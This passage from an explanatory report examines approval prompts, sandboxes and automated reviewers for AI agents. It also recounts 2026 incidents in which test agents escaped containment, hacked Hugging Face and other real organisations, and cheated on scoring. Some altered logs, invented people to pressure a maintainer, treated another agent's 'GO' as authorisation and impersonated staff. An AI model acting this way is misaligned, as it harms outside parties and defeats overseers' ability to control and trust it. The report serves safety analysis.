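- **Memory.** Agents can keep conversation history and facts for later runs. Someone who allows a small difference on one invoice may find that the agent remembers this as a general rule and ignores similar differences every month. A prompt before emails wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would have no complaint to send. Microsoft's *From Local to Production* (2026) listed new memory features in its cloud service as a preview in April.
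- **Hosting and recovery.** Developers can run agents as a cloud service, also a preview feature in April, so closing a laptop no longer ends the run. Workflows can recover from interruptions and retry failed steps. A retry is harmless for an invoice lookup but can duplicate a payment.
- **Local access.** A preview feature called Agent Harness gives agents a command line and access to files on the machine where they run.
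- **Coding agents.** A workflow can include Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, which run their own loop of planning, tool calls and file edits. A developer who marks functions in Agent Framework shouldn't assume that the marks also cover those edits, and needs to check the coding agent's own permission settings.

Memory and recovery are useful for the invoice task, which repeats every month and may take days. The developer can reduce the risk by storing agreed exceptions in a table that a person can inspect and by limiting automatic retries to read-only steps.

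### Documented defaults

In the table, "available" means that the developer has to add or switch on the feature.

| Feature | Python | .NET | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a function runs | Available, for each function | Available, for each function | Undated |
| Review of a Magentic plan | Available, off by default | On by default | Undated |
| Limits on a Magentic run | Available; sample uses 10 rounds, 3 stalls, 2 resets | Available; same sample values | Undated |
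| Specialists' work as separate Magentic outputs | Available; only the final answer by default | Option not yet available | Undated |
| Running code in Magentic | Available; sample adds a hosted code interpreter | Available; sample adds a hosted code interpreter | Undated |
| Command line and files through Agent Harness | Preview | Preview | 3 April 2026 |
| Workflow checkpoints | Available | Available | 3 April 2026 |
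| Packages for Telegram, A2A and MCP | Available | – | 26 August 2026 |

The sample limits are not defaults, so a developer should set each one explicitly. Microsoft's .NET sample also turns off a warning that the Magentic types are experimental, although the July announcement called them stable. These settings are therefore worth checking against the installed version.

In Python, if the developer hasn't marked any functions as needing approval or switched on plan review, a Magentic team can read the invoices, decide which are wrong and email the suppliers without asking anyone.

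## Claude Code's permission prompts: what people do when asked to approve

A framework can hold an email until somebody answers the approval prompt, but it can't make that person read the email. Anthropic has published figures on how people answer such prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code isn't an AutoGen system and its users are mostly programmers, so the figures may not carry over to a manager approving complaints to suppliers. But the basic situation is the same, since the agent proposes to run a command or change a file and waits for a yes or no.

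At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, use the network or run most commands.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't state how many prompts it counted or over what period for either figure, so the rise could come from a change in users, settings or counting.

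The rates also exclude commands that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

Careful and careless reviewers can both have high approval rates. If one in 1,000 prompts is for a harmful command, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of the prompts, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Both rates are above 97%, and the few refusals people actually made may have been for commands that were clumsy rather than harmful.

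Some indirect evidence suggests that most agent actions are harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls as irreversible. Those calls came from customers' own agents, not from Claude Code, and a reversible action can still do harm.

Anthropic interprets the approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people click without reading, and points out that users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, so users might reject plans more often than commands even if they read every prompt.

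### What changes with experience

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

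Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of supervision. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists explicitly involves a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

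The comparison doesn't show that experience changed anyone's behaviour. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more corrections. Prompts were on by default, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting that turns them off.

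Long turns are also harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and interrupting the agent after 20 minutes is too late to stop it from deleting the wrong folder after 10.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

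To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, so that the researchers would know which command was dangerous. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a feature in which a model reviews actions in place of the user.

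| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | **937 (89%)** | **116 (11%)** | **1,053** |

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it has limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and developers may be more careful with a project they care about. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably helped auto mode too. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support making its own product the default.

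Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

People did better in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where they refused 45% of unsafe actions even with the shortest description. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, while the testers here saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The two studies differed in many other ways, but both results fit the idea that people stop looking for dangers that rarely appear.

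Supervising an agent can also help people avoid manipulation. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, often because they ended the task once the agent did something unexpected. However, they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and eight missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the browser.

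### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

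Most participants (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This extra scrutiny might make a reviewer better at catching an obvious deletion than the overall approval rate suggests, but it wouldn't help with a harmful command that looks routine.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, the share was 61%. Reviewing the code later doesn't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

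People who knew about the risks didn't seem to review actions more closely either. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents more may hear about more incidents, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused it.

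Both studies relied on volunteers and self-reports, which may miss carelessness that reviewers don't notice in themselves. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of their 583 submissions, including 251 that people had completed too quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people who could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but who might not have noticed it at the time. The surveys are therefore better at showing which requests people care about than at estimating how many dangerous ones people would stop.

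Some prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the study examined. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those reports, and the prompts had given too little information in 31. Some reports involved both problems.

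### Replacing prompts with a sandbox

Agents can send fewer prompts if they work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when they need something outside it. In Claude Code's version, the operating system limits which folders programs can change and which servers they can contact. The limits also apply to any programs that a command starts, so they would still hold if `setup.py` contained something unexpected. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

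At that rate, someone who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. The remaining prompts may also be easier to judge, because each one is about crossing a boundary, such as connecting to a new server. But Anthropic gives no sample size, period or method for the 84% figure, and its own engineers may work differently from other users. The figure also doesn't measure harm, and an agent in the sandbox can still delete the wrong file inside the permitted folder.

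Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues for relying on such boundaries because a model-based defence always misses something and judging prompts requires expertise. A programmer may know what a shell command does, but an office worker usually doesn't. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, therefore runs its code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user chooses and any connections they add.

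The boundary has to be in place before the agent starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project, so even a user who read prompts carefully would have had no chance to refuse. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

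### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Auto mode goes further than Magentic-UI's action guard, which used a model to decide when to ask a person. Here the model makes the decision itself, as Anthropic describes:

1. Actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files, go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned.
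3. A quick first pass allows the action or flags it, and leans towards flagging.
4. If the first pass flags the action, a second pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

Auto mode's reviewer doesn't see tool results, so it can't treat an attacker's text in a document as part of the user's request, as the reviewer in KAIROS did. The agent also can't persuade the reviewer to allow an action. The disadvantage is that if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

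Anthropic published these error rates for the first version:

| Test set | Error | After the first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

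The second pass removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

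In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the model overwrite the project's history. The user can settle this at once at a permission prompt, because they know what they meant.

Independent researchers got much worse results on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" and placed similar jobs, some belonging to other people, next to the right one. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions that followed (81%). Some kinds of action never reached the reviewing model. Of the actions it examined, it allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

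Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed every task to be ambiguous. They also tested an early version of auto mode, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether code is going to a public or private place. Apollo Research, a safety company that tested the system for Anthropic with artificial attacks, found that missed attacks fell from 12% to 7% after such changes. That test doesn't show whether auto mode now handles vague requests better.

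Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that auto mode isn't worse in practice, but the modes may not explain the difference, because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

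Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, wanted more independent confirmation of the security claims in the announcement.

A reviewer could also judge what a command does rather than how it looks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A separate model receives a report of the effects, and Caper then keeps the changes or undoes them. On a benchmark in which the harm was hidden inside other programs, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in a harmful outcome, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks.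 These are the developers' own results. Caper can't undo a sent email, so the copy has to be cut off from the outside world.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple condition helps to compare these options. A gate is worth its cost when

$$p \times q \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $q$ is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, $L$ is the loss it would cause, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

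As an invented example, suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful ($p = 0.001$), each harmful action loses \$10,000, and each prompt costs \$1 of someone's time. A reviewer who stops 60% of harmful actions ($q = 0.6$) saves an average of $0.001 \times 0.6 \times 10{,}000 = 6$ dollars per prompt. If fatigue cuts $q$ to 0.1, the saving falls to \$1, which only covers the cost of asking. At the testers' average of 13.6%, the saving would be \$1.36. At the 5% they managed after 50 prompts, it would be 50 cents, less than the prompt costs.

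Asking only about suspicious actions raises $p$. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, an automated reviewer that flags 83% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the others will flag 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. A person who sees only those gets about 483 prompts instead of 100,000, and about one in six is for a harmful action. With fewer prompts, the person probably also stays more alert.

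But in this arrangement, the person never sees the 17 harmful actions that the automated reviewer missed. And if they refuse only 60% of the flagged harmful actions, they approve 33 that the reviewer would have blocked. Auto mode usually avoids the second problem by having the agent look for another way before it involves the user.

The formula treats each prompt separately, although every additional prompt may lower $q$ for the others. Asking for approval to draw a harmless chart can do damage if it makes the user less likely to read the prompt before a payment. The formula also uses an average $p$, but an attacker can choose the timing and make a particular action almost certain to be harmful.

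Some losses, such as the publication of someone's medical records, have no sensible price, so multiplying a guessed probability by an invented sum doesn't help to decide whether an agent may risk them. The user who spends time on the prompt may also not be the person harmed by a mistake. A customer may suffer if the agent deletes the wrong database, so a user who considers only their own interests will approve too quickly. The formula also leaves out the downside of refusing harmless actions and the benefit of corrections, such as the request for percentages in AutoGen's plotting task.

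### The dispute over full autonomy

According to Anthropic's summary, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. This argument is hard to dismiss because Anthropic itself expects the possible damage to grow as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic also notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

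Keeping a person in the process may not reduce the risk if that person approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes why this happens. Users have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, and people tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. This approval rate doesn't show that the agent is safe alone, and it is also a reason to give the agent less power or the person fewer and clearer decisions.

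The better evidence supports developers who prefer sandboxes and automated review to constant prompts. Fatigue doesn't affect a sandbox, and auto mode's block rate in the tester experiment didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather assess whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

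Critics can answer that these substitutes have gaps too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed the ways products reduce approval fatigue and found that each one either widens what the system trusts or relies on a correctly configured sandbox. Isolation failed in several incidents in 2026. The best figures for auto mode come from the company that sells it, and the results of Ji and colleagues show how far performance can fall when a request is vague. Another option is to keep a person approving actions but show them fewer prompts, since someone who sees five a day may do much better than someone who sees hundreds.

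Others would vary the agent's autonomy by task. Feng and colleagues (2025) defined five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who only watches. The cost condition supports varying autonomy, because $L$ is very different for drawing a chart and for changing a production database. Developers seem to agree in principle, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

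In practice, the autonomy that respondents gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. Most of the rest is unexplained, and could include developers who vary autonomy by task in their own ways. For six of seven types of action, respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did.

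Asking users to write the rules may not fix this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt, where they approved most of the actions that went too far. An organisation that wants autonomy to depend on the task should probably set the limits for dangerous actions centrally and let users tighten but not loosen them.

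## Agents that reached real systems during tests (2026)

A sandbox blocks only what its builders have closed off. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to plant malicious code in public software. The laboratories and evaluators were using their own agent systems, not AutoGen. In all three cases, no one approved the agents' individual actions.

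The rates don't apply to an office assistant built on AutoGen, because these agents had hacking tasks and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Most of the agents in the OpenAI incident also used a research prototype trained for persistence. But other developers can make the same mistakes, such as leaving a network connection open, letting separate agents share a service or assigning an impossible task.

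### OpenAI: isolated agents that found one another

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, to prove it. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet access, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The agents shared access to an internal package repository so that they could install software. They began leaving one another messages there and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in the repository to reach the internet.

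METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents ran programs on 41 of its production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

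The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most had already worked out their flags by cheating. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI's version did not. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring, while OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions. If METR is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the main motive.

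Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and restricted network access. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in evaluations and reinforcement-learning training that involve tools. The monitoring requirement covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the attack.

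### Anthropic: a simulation connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

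Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
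| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best, but each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often an agent attacks a real system once it can reach one, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a working connection.

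The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them until the review in late July. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. It plans to monitor test records continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. By September it had also temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

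### AISI: internet access switched on deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and the agents did not breach that barrier. But AISI had set no technical limit to keep their attacks within the simulation.

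In ten of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

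The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a solution within the rules. Staff will also have to justify internet access for each evaluation.

### Boundaries, instructions and other agents

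**A wrongly configured boundary** was the main cause at Anthropic. A short program that tries to contact an outside server before each evaluation would probably have revealed the open connection. The same test might have found nothing at OpenAI, where the direct connection was blocked and the way out was through the package repository. Developers therefore also need to check what every service inside the sandbox can reach, and whether agents can use it to contact one another. For example, if an AutoGen developer gives each agent its own container but connects them all to one shared folder, the agents can still contact one another through that folder.

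**Agents exceeding their instructions.** OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to use only the specified vulnerability. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and attacked it anyway. It is less clear whether the agents in the other two cases exceeded their instructions, because Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the secret and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. Those agents did things the testers hadn't intended, but they didn't always violate a written instruction.

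Impossible tasks made this more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Like Magentic-One's agents after a failed login, they kept looking for another way when they should have reported that they were stuck. Limiting the length of runs would help, as would scoring that rewards agents for reporting broken tasks. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases. This won't solve the whole problem, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had the information to solve the task properly.

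**Agents influencing one another.** METR looked at 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to stop the volunteers from completing their own tasks.

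One agent paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. It made the same mistake as the systems in Lazer and colleagues' tests that accepted a forged reviewer's approval. Nothing outside the model checked whether the second agent had authority to approve the action.

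Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But as in the Cornell Tech experiments, one agent's refusal didn't stop the others.

### Where a person could have stopped the runs

OpenAI had no approval prompt before individual actions, but its staff had several chances to intervene. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

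| Date | What staff had found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | An ExploitGym run was behind suspicious network activity and was using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
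| 5 July | After an outage, the package repository showed signs of an administrator-level takeover | Staff took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually | Staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs |

The restart on 7 July was the best point to require human approval, because it was a single decision that came before the attack and did not have to be made within minutes. But the approver would have needed to know why the agents had built a message board and whether the known weaknesses had been fixed. Without that information, the restart would have looked safe. The agents had a new board the day after the restart. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough, because the agents later found other weaknesses.

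At Anthropic, an approval prompt before Mythos 5 published its package might not have helped. Staff believed that the machines had no internet access, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the public package registry for part of the simulation. The prompt would have needed to include independent evidence of where the connection led. A person who checked the network before the first run would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

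AISI could have used approval prompts more effectively, because its agents needed the internet mainly to download tools. A developer could allow downloads from a fixed list of sites and require approval before an agent creates an account, sends a message or proposes a change to someone else's code. People might have been able to review those requests for only 122 runs, although AISI doesn't report how many there would have been.

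The maintainer who refused the malicious code acted as a human check, but that check belonged to the target of the attack. AISI acknowledges that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance. An agent may also try to manipulate the reviewer, as the invented supporters show, so reviewers shouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of who else approves.

### More activity than people can read

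OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody could have approved their actions one by one. The 70,000 messages and files arrived within about five days, and reading each for just 30 seconds would take about 580 hours. That estimate leaves out everything the agents did between messages. It also assumes that the reader stays alert throughout, which is doubtful given the experiments with Claude Code's prompts.

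Reviewing the runs afterwards was not much easier. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each contained only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading the whole set would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR's three investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR can't rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. One analysis agent suggested that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because other agents on the message board had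 approved it.

The records weren't fully reliable. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases it found were small tests, but more careful tampering would be harder to detect. OpenAI claims in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two are describing different logs. A system that relies on review after a run should keep its records somewhere the agents can't change them.

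People can still supervise at this scale if software selects what they see. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so that estimate may be too optimistic for a new kind of attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June.

OpenAI has therefore changed what happens if staff are unsure. Its monitors should notify people within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a better default than letting a run continue, but an hour is a long time for agents this fast. On 11 July, the agents posted working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems 26 minutes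 after they first extracted data from one of its servers. Software could pause the run as soon as it detects something serious, and a person could then decide whether to restart it. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

*Niewinny asystent?*, published by the Polish technology site GeekWeek, describes an October test by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI agents. About 40 agents were told never to give up looking for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. Although the model's built-in safeguards were switched on, the agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed this.

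Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to them. The staff received 487 messages in three hours, and some of the agents posed as Epoch AI employees, engineers or auditors to request access. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, almost two weeks after the first incident.
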